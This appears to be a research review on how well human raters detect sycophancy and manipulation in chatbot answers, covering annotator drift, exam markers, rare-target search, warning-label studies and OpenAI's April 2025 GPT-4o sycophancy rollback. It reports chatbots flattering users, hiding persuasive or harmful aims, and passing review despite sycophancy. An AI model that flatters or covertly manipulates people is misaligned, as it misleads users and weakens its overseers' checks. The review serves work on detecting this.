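The CPR trials used manikins that measure every compression and can show at once whether it was deep enough. The American Heart Association recommends feedback devices because instructors judging by eye are often unreliable. Raters usually have no such device. Unless a flattering reply was planted as a test item with a known answer, they may never learn that they missed it, and experts may disagree on whether it was flattering. Two minutes of practice could therefore improve a nurse's skill more than a rater's.

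Physical and mental skills may also fade at different speeds, as the 1998 analysis suggests. Spacing probably helps raters and red-teamers too, given the results in mathematics, but these trials don't show that a monthly interval would be right for them.

CPR also has a stable target. A nurse who practises monthly for a year aims for the same compression depth of 50 to 60 millimetres each time, whereas a rater's practice examples can go out of date with the next model.

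## How judgement drifts while annotators, exam markers and screeners work

Studies of annotators, exam markers and airport screeners suggest that daily work sometimes keeps raters' skills sharp, in which case they would need few refreshers. This seems to depend largely on how often people come across faults and whether anyone tells them when they miss one.

### Labelling the same texts twice

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, including flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. After training on the definitions, each person labelled 30 dialogues in a week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

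The table shows how far they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | With each other, first round | With each other, second round | With their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

The experts became slightly more consistent with each other, but the non-experts did not, and the overall change was not significant. Confidence rose in every group, from an average of 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, so the non-experts became surer of their labels without agreeing more.

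On average, annotators repeated 65% of their technique labels in the second round, when they reread the same dialogues a few weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their flattery labels, among the highest rates for any technique, but only 40.8% of their labels for "liking", a vaguer category. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but there was no answer key to check them against.

The researchers also used the labels to teach AI models, which did slightly better with those from the second round. Given 30 labelled examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with second-round labels and 0.521 with first-round ones, measured by overlap with the annotators' labels on the main batch. The annotators may have improved, but a calibration session after the first round had also cleared up technical misunderstandings. The second round and the main batch both came after that session, so their labels might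 match better for that reason alone. Nobody took a test after a break from the work, so the study doesn't show how long any improvement would last.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring how often annotators agree with themselves, as well as with each other, to find out how stable their labels are. In a separate 2023 experiment on hate speech, Abercrombie's group found that self-agreement fell over time. A fall is hard to interpret by itself, because annotators who have learned something since the first reading will also disagree with their earlier labels.

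A much longer gap produced much larger changes in Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return", then repeated the task twice for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale like the one above, agreement between runs was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for which functions they were given. The expert had devised the functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before.

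A rater might likewise flag the same odd sentence twice but call it flattery in March and false reassurance in June. If so, asking whether an answer has any fault would give more consistent results than asking which type of fault it has. This is only a suggestion, because the study followed one person and its categories had names but no written definitions.

### Months on one task

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that people can do repetitive work for months without getting worse. It analyses about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

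| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers' time per item also fell, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. A worker's accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

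Hata and colleagues mostly measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which could hide a change in everyone's standards. But when they sent 15,000 items to new voters six months later, the majority verdict was the same for 99.3% of them. The tasks were also easy, which is a bigger problem when applying the findings to raters. Someone who can still tell after three months whether a picture matches its description may be less consistent at judging whether an answer is too deferential.

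The researchers then tested whether workers were only doing enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict standard (96% correct on planted items) or a lenient one (70%), and showed only some of them their running score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The strict standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it. If a developer introduces planted items with a visible pass mark and average accuracy goes up, the raters who remain may be no more accurate than they were before.

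*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who trained together on 65 tweets and then labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 more. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which they finished about ten weeks after starting. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, a sign that they may have been labelling without much thought.

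Agreement depended mostly on how close together the students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The long gaps came mainly in later batches, when the students had deadlines and exams to prepare for, so some of the fall in agreement may reflect scheduling or tiredness rather than a loss of skill. The early agreement may also have been inflated. The software hid the students' labels from each other, but those who labelled a tweet within the same minute could have been sitting together and discussing it.

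### Weekly feedback from an expert

The Setswana project and the influence study had no correct answers to check against, so they could not show whether annotators had improved or only changed their habits. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert supply correct answers while two teams looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Each week the expert relabelled 100 of the memes, reported the errors and met the annotators to discuss them.

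The annotators' agreement with each other was a poor guide to whether they were right, as it did not correlate significantly with their agreement with the expert. Discussing and revising their labels together before submitting them raised agreement with the expert from between 0.13 and 0.38 for individual annotators to between 0.46 and 0.61.

In the larger team, errors were significantly less common over weeks 2 to 13 than in the first week, before annotators had received any feedback. Feedback seemed to work best on wrongly added labels. These errors rose sharply for particular techniques in weeks 3 and 7, then fell quickly after the expert discussed them. Missed techniques were the most common error, with 1,102 cases compared with 706 wrongly added labels, and they stayed frequent throughout. There was no team without feedback, so ordinary practice may have caused some of the improvement.

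It makes sense that misses are harder to correct. An annotator who confuses two techniques can learn a rule for telling them apart, but one who overlooks a technique may already understand its definition, just as hospital staff could know how to check a link and still not think to do it.

Bassi and colleagues also propose a formula for deciding when the expert should step in. If annotators have an error rate p and the expert finds Z errors in a sample, the new rate is

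p / (1 + bZ),

where b measures how much they learn from each error. In their worked example, b is 0.00046 and the expert checks 362 decisions. An error rate of 80% would then fall to about 71% after one session, while a rate of 20% would fall only to about 19%. Feedback therefore becomes less valuable as annotators improve, and the expert can wait longer between sessions. By their estimate, scheduling sessions this way would have reduced the cost of the project from 5,469 to 4,716, though they warn against taking the comparison literally.

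The formula does not account for forgetting. Its predicted error rate can fall after a session but never rises between sessions, whereas the actual rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh sessions. A developer using the formula to schedule retraining would need to add a term for decay, which the project did not estimate.

### Exam markers

Exam boards have worried about drift for decades, since a pupil's grade should not depend on the day someone marks the essay. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between markers who gradually depart from the agreed criteria during a session and those who apply them differently from one session to the next.

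Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 markers who scored writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. At the end, the markers rescored work from the first day. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Markers' daily severity also differed from their overall average, so a single correction for each marker would have been wrong on some days.

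Over longer periods, drift has no consistent direction. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers several rounds of the same American exams. Scoring standards were fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short English answers. For English essays, they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency were not stable over time, which made it hard to predict a marker's behaviour from the previous year's.

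Measurement Incorporated estimates that drift changed pupils' final results by less than one point, on scales several hundred points long. When many markers contribute to the results, one marker's harshness can offset another's leniency. Training a model on many raters' judgements has a similar averaging effect, but averaging would not help if all the raters gradually became more tolerant of flattery.

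Daily records from a well-supervised scoring programme show very little drift among markers as a group. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study from the same company, analysed 1,329 people who scored short English answers from 0 to 2. Of the answers they marked, 5% had already been scored by experts, and the markers could not easily tell which. On their first day, markers differed from the expert score by an average of 0.16 points. This barely changed over the following weeks, though individuals varied considerably from day to day.

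Differences between markers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 22% for differences between the answers. Markers' experience made no difference. Those who made a two-point error while qualifying but still passed were slightly less accurate later. Because the answers had such a large effect, a rater's score on a developer's planted items can fall from one month to the next simply because the second set was harder.

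This stability does not show what would happen without supervision. The markers had a scoring guide and sample answers for every score, and supervisors used the planted answers to find markers who were scoring inaccurately and give them feedback. No comparison group worked without these supports.

An exam board can correct for a marker who has drifted by adjusting their scores or retraining them. If someone is half a point too harsh, the board can add half a point to their scores, provided it checks often enough to catch the changes that Congdon and McQueen found. But a fixed adjustment can't help with a marker who is too harsh on one script and too lenient on the next. Retraining may help most with that problem. Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, found that training made essay markers more consistent with themselves but was less successful at getting them all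 to apply the same standard. It therefore seems sensible to retrain erratic markers and adjust the scores of those who are consistently too strict or too lenient.

### Why people miss rare faults

Exam markers see weak, average and good answers every day. Seriously manipulative answers are much rarer in a rater's work, and people are worse at finding things they don't often see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rarer.

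In a series of follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues found that rarity mainly affected response bias (c) and not discrimination (d′). People became more reluctant to report a target, so they missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Anyone who wants to maximise correct answers should do exactly that. If a proportion p of items is faulty, and the assumptions behind d′ hold, overall accuracy is highest when

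c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

The table shows what this means for a rater whose d′ is 2.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Best c for overall accuracy | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

Most people do not change their threshold as much as the formula recommends. But a company that pays raters for overall accuracy rewards them for moving it in that direction. When one output in a hundred is faulty, a rater can score 99% by never flagging anything. The company can counter this by penalising misses more heavily than false alarms. At a fault rate of 10%, the penalty for a miss would have to be nine times as large to bring the best c back to zero.

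Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let viewers take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. The viewers had got used to pressing "absent" and sometimes pressed it just as they noticed the target. Wolfe's group later found that an undo button did not solve the problem in harder searches, but it would be easy to add one to a rating form.

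The effect also occurs with text. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock found that people were worse at identifying malicious emails when these made up a smaller share of their inbox. This is one reason the German employees' screenshot test, in which half of the emails were phishing, was a best case.

Rarity can have the opposite effect when the quality being judged comes in degrees. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a range between blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call purplish dots blue. Their judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in a similar way. In a 2021 study, Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and others traced the difference between the two effects largely to feedback. People who learned after each dot whether they were right became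 more reluctant to report rare targets, while those without feedback widened their definition.

Flattery is also a matter of degree, and raters often get no feedback, so they may start to flag ordinary politeness as a model improves and blatant flattery becomes rare. A chart of flagged answers would then make it look as if the model had not improved. Fixed examples at each level of flattery would help reveal the shift in raters' standards, much as sample answers do for exam markers.

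### False threats in airport scanners

Airports face an extreme version of the low-prevalence problem, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the item see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. The system gives screeners practice and feedback, and the airport a record of hits.

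False alarms are harder to measure, because a flagged bag with no inserted threat may still contain an object that deserves a closer look. The system therefore records a hit rate but doesn't provide a reliable d′. There seems to be little published evidence from working airports on whether inserted threats improve the detection of real ones, partly because airports keep detection rates secret.

In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 American security officers at the end of their training. The officers first searched three blocks of simulated bags without feedback, and at most 5% of the bags contained a threat. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers learned whether each answer was right. The last block again had few threats and no feedback.

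Like the volunteers, the officers detected threats better when threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat. The effect of a short burst of frequent targets with feedback had therefore carried over to work in which targets were rare. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because all the officers did the blocks in the same order. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasted beyond the session.

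This burst resembles a booster, but it mostly changed how readily the officers flagged items, so it would suit only raters who have become too reluctant to flag.

Planting a few faults in ordinary work is a weaker treatment. Suppose one answer in a thousand is manipulative and a developer makes 5% of the work planted items, the same share as in the exam programme. If half of the planted items are sound, so that false alarms can be counted, about 2.6% of answers will contain a fault. Faults would be 26 times as common as before, but still rare enough for people to miss many of them. At this level, planted items are useful mainly for measuring raters' accuracy. To change raters' habits, a developer would probably need concentrated sessions as well.

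Planted items also have to resemble the faults that matter. Hata and colleagues made 11,290 different ones so that workers could not memorise them, but designed them to be obvious. One was the caption "a very tall sailboat" on a picture of a woman in a white dress. Items like this identify people who aren't paying attention, but a rater could pass them all and still be unable to recognise subtle flattery.

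### When practice preserves a skill

Practice is most likely to preserve a skill when the fault is common and someone explains the errors. Exam markers have both advantages, and as a group they kept their accuracy for weeks. A score alone may not be enough. Hata's workers were not significantly more accurate when they could see their ratings, and practice with feedback but no explanations produced no gain in the experiments by Geissler and colleagues.

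Without feedback, practice can make a mistake habitual. When a rater overlooks a manipulative answer, the next answer appears just as it would have after a correct judgement, so the miss feels like a success. According to Hata and colleagues, most workers settle on a method within their first few tasks and keep to it. About 7% of those describing pictures drifted towards generic sentences that were accurate enough to pass but fitted almost any image. Workers have little reason to drop a bad habit that earns the same pay as a good one, so feedback is probably most useful in a rater's first days.

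Hata and colleagues suggest that employers can check workers less often once the workers have proved reliable. That is reasonable for captions, because a correct answer stays correct, but raters need to be checked more often again whenever the model changes.

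## Warnings and training against flattering or persuasive chatbots

Studies conflict on whether warnings and training protect people against flattering or persuasive chatbots, even before any effect could wear off. Warnings roughly halved the effect of chatbots that tried to change people's political views, but a similar warning did little measurable good against a chatbot that took people's side in their private quarrels. Nearly all of these experiments tested how well users resist a chatbot's influence on themselves, whereas raters have to recognise flattery or manipulation in answers that were often written for somebody else.

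### Labels on a flattering chatbot

People became less willing to repair a personal conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic chatbot, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Yet they trusted the chatbot more, and rated its answers higher, than people who used a less agreeable version.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help. They recruited 2,800 people and analysed the results of 2,610. Each person had an eight-turn conversation about a real dispute of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. Another added that it might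 "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table gives the effects of the other two banners (d, compared with no label), with 95% confidence intervals for the outcomes that measure influence. A successful label would lower every outcome except the last, which it would raise.

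| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

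For both labels, the first four effects were significant and the last two were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than it first appears. The strongest label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which are almost the same size, though only one is significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the strongest label's effect on willingness to repair met that test. The labels could therefore still have a small benefit, but not a large one.

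### Warnings about persuasion

Results were better when the chatbot openly argued a case. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively.

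Attitudes in the unwarned groups moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. The warning reduced this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant benefit.

When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by a modest amount, about two points. But the 48% figure may understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without a conversation in between, and a warning about chatbots would not stop that.

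Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, obtained a similar result with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim. The label alone probably failed because at least 98% of people, even in the unlabelled group, already knew that they had been talking to an AI.

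Both experiments measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. Neither included a chatbot that gave balanced advice, so the experiments cannot show whether warned people became better at discounting weak arguments or simply gave less weight to everything they read. The difference matters because *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that using a measurably sycophantic AI still improved people's accuracy on objective tasks, a benefit they would lose if they learned to ignore the AI.

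### Why the results differ

The wording of the warnings does not explain the conflict, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning and the sycophancy label were equally tentative. Both described what a chatbot "may" do.

A better explanation is that people can resist an argument more easily than agreement. Someone who expects a sales pitch can look for gaps and think of objections, and people who had read the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment reported more counterarguing. Someone whose chatbot agrees with them has no opposing claim to argue against. People who saw the labels tested by Ibrahim and colleagues felt just as understood and validated as before, and this feeling may be what influences them.

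The chatbot may also do harm by leaving things out. In the 2025 experiments on personal conflicts, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A user who knows that the chatbot is biased still has to think of the missing perspective on their own.

Persuasive chatbots may also flatter less. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a model that researchers had told to support a particular stance was far less sycophantic than one without an assigned position. The political experiments therefore probably tested resistance to argument more than resistance to flattery.

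Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide some evidence against this explanation. Their chatbot argued for the policy whether or not the user already favoured it, and they found no sign that the effect of the disclosure depended on the user's initial support. But giving a user more reasons for a policy is different from approving of how the user treated a friend.

The topic could also matter, because people may find it harder to admit that they wronged someone than to adjust a view on housing. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. That suggests that whether a chatbot agrees or argues with people matters more than whether the topic is personal or political.

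Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict. Orchinik and Rand recorded attitudes before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only afterwards how right they had been, and the disputes varied widely. Everyone in their experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so nobody can calculate what share of its influence a label removed. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, halving a large shift produced an effect of 0.25. If flattery shifted people's judgement by much less, a label that halved its influence could easily produce an effect near 0.1, too small for Ibrahim and colleagues to detect reliably. A direct comparison would give people the same topic, warning and measures, and vary only whether the chatbot agreed with them.

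Even perfect reasoning might not fully protect users from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic drifted into false beliefs less often than those who did not, but some still did. These informed users quickly became sceptical of a chatbot that constantly agreed with them, so moderate sycophancy could be harder to guard against. Raters who have learned from blatant examples may also find moderate sycophancy harder to guard against.

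### Help that disappears with the assistant

The largest reduction in influence came from a tool that pointed out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that named the tactics in each reply, highlighted the words that used them and explained what aim they might serve. The beliefs of people with the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people without it.

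In interviews about an early version of the tool, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the labels made this clearer. Most people ignored a side panel with a full list of tactics but read short tags attached to a message. A rating form could use similar tags. But the experiment tested people while they had the tool, so it does not show whether they learned to recognise the tactics themselves.

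Two studies of misinformation suggest that the effects of warnings and training might not last. In Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, 80 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real, then discussed them with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but fell back to 60% when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards.

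The same team then followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with the chatbot and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people were using it. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so people could improve their accuracy simply by accepting its answer.

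| Change from week 0 to week 4 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy at the start of a session | −6.8, not significant |
| Unaided accuracy on new items after using the AI | −15.3 |

Almost all of the significant decline in accuracy came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. This suggests that participants became worse at telling fake items from real ones, not just that their response bias changed.

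This does not prove that the AI eroded their skill, because no comparison group judged the items for a month without it. Boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. The drop was also smaller at the start of sessions, which suggests that some of it was temporary, and the researchers mention tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot as possible causes. The study does show that unaided judgement did not visibly improve after a month of assisted practice.

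The type of help may matter. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to spot fakes better unaided at the start of sessions (correlation 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave the answer at once tended to do worse (−0.31). These correlations could have other causes, such as the chatbot responding differently to more capable people. Still, a developer that gives raters an AI assistant should also test them without it, since their assisted accuracy may be a poor measure of their own skill.

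### Training users to ask better questions

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson on sycophancy. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after it. Everyone watched a video introducing sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing prompts, while the other learned five ways to discourage sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism or evidence.

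After the specialised lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to place a user's wrong choices at the same positions in its own ranking (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it included those wrong choices just as often, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Part of the improvement may have been a return to normal, because before the lesson the chatbot had copied the specialised group more closely than the other group on a related measure.

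Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment compared two kinds of lesson rather than training with no training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

The lesson by Koyuturk and colleagues changed what people typed, which changed what the chatbot wrote. Raters who judge a finished answer cannot use this prompting skill. Red-teamers might use it in reverse, by stating a mistaken belief in their prompts to see whether the model agrees.

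### Noticing flattery without a warning

People often fail to notice sycophancy when nobody has told them to look for it. After their debugging experiment, Bo and colleagues asked the 24 students to describe any differences between the agreeable and the corrective chatbot. Twelve noticed none. Five noticed something but attributed it to tone, formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy.

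The students didn't notice the chatbot's agreeableness, even though it had a large effect on their work. With the corrective chatbot, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for the poor results, assuming they had asked bad questions.

Students with more chatbot experience were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but it did less damage to frequent users' understanding of the task. People seem able to partly resist a flattering chatbot without being able to identify what is wrong with it. If so, testing whether people resist sycophancy does not show whether they can detect it.

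The students had harder conditions than most raters. They were busy with another task, used the chatbots one after the other, and didn't know that the difference between them mattered. A rater who sees two answers side by side and is told to look for flattery should do better, but may still miss it if they know little about the subject, because an answer that confirms their own mistake will look correct to them.

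### Labelled examples that did not help

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, recruited seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models. The students read the reasoning that a model had written before answering each of 60 harmful requests, and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. Some could study 100 labelled examples first.

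| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| F1 score for safe answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines the share of safe answers that people identified with the share of their "safe" verdicts that were correct. With only three or four people in each group, the differences in accuracy and F1 mean little, and the test cannot rule out that examples help. Up to three-quarters of the answers in the researchers' datasets were unsafe, so a person who always predicted "unsafe" could have been nearly as accurate as either group.

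In interviews, the students said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which were not consistently related to the answer. One spent over an hour on the examples without finding a usable strategy. Another did not consult them because the task seemed intuitive, and a third estimated that studying all the examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

The examples had labels but no explanations. In experiments by Geissler and colleagues, similar practice with feedback did not improve deepfake detection. The reasoning may also have contained too few reliable clues for any training on it to help. Most raters have an easier task because they can read the final answer rather than predict it. Before paying for retraining, a developer should check that experts can find the fault in the text.

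### Resisting flattery and detecting it

A warning to users succeeds if they make better decisions, whereas a warning to raters succeeds if they give flattering answers lower scores, even if some of the flattery affects them personally. People who saw the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested judged the chatbot to be less objective, which is at least part of the effect a developer would want from raters. The strongest label also lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answer quality (d = −0.14).

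These effects are very small. With a difference of 0.11, a random person who saw the label would rate the chatbot as less objective than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment also can't separate discrimination from response bias, because nobody rated a fair chatbot. People told that a chatbot might flatter them could have marked down an honest one just as much. Testing a warning for raters would require both sycophantic and sound answers, including sound answers that agree with the user because the user is right.

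Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Raters who read someone else's conversation probably have an advantage over users here, because they do not have to admit to being flattered. They lose this advantage when they chat with the model themselves and then score its replies, because they are then users too.

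The question on the rating form could matter as much as the warning. In two user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective AI lower on respect and satisfaction than sycophantic versions. Raters who score how satisfying an answer feels could therefore reward flattery even if they can recognise it, which is another reason to include a separate question about flattery.

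### The missing delayed tests

No published study appears to have taught people to recognise sycophancy, manipulation or factual errors in a chatbot's answers and tested them again weeks later. Komissarov lists a delayed follow-up among the requirements for a proper test of his inoculation proposal. He expects a warning alone to be weaker than letting students experience being misled by an AI, but nobody has compared how long the effects of each last.

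The closest study with a delayed follow-up measured an attitude rather than a skill. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a guided conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The effect was the same size 14 days later, though the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about half. Humility might make people readier to question an answer that agrees with them, but it would not help them know what to look for, and the study did not test whether participants could spot a flawed answer.

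Unlike a lesson, a warning banner that stays on the screen doesn't have to be remembered, but people may stop paying attention to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their disclosure could weaken as users get used to it, though their participants saw it during only one conversation. A rater might see the same reminder above hundreds of answers a week, so a developer would need to test whether it still changes ratings after the first few days, and whether rewording it or showing it less often would help.

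## Testers at AI developers: the GPT-4o sycophancy episode and red-team practice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release, but OpenAI went ahead. More recent training for the testers would therefore probably not have changed the outcome.

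### How the update passed review

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the episode to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes how the company trained and reviewed the update.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

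Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage. Experienced model designers at the company also spend time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". They know the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

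The automated evaluations of the April update generally looked good, but those OpenAI used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Only the expert testers had doubts. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the update.

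*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day, and that the company had come to treat the return rate as an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the version prolonged conversations and praised users too readily.

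The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but recorded only a vaguer concern about tone. Several students in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment also noticed something different about the agreeable chatbot and attributed it to tone. Training testers to name a fault precisely could make their warnings harder to dismiss.

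One correct warning doesn't show that the testers are reliable, because OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they objected to most updates, the company had some reason to discount this objection. OpenAI could measure their reliability by recording each tester's verdict before every release and comparing it with what users later discover. This would take a long time, since GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year. A quicker check would be to include a deliberately sycophantic version among the candidates without telling the testers.

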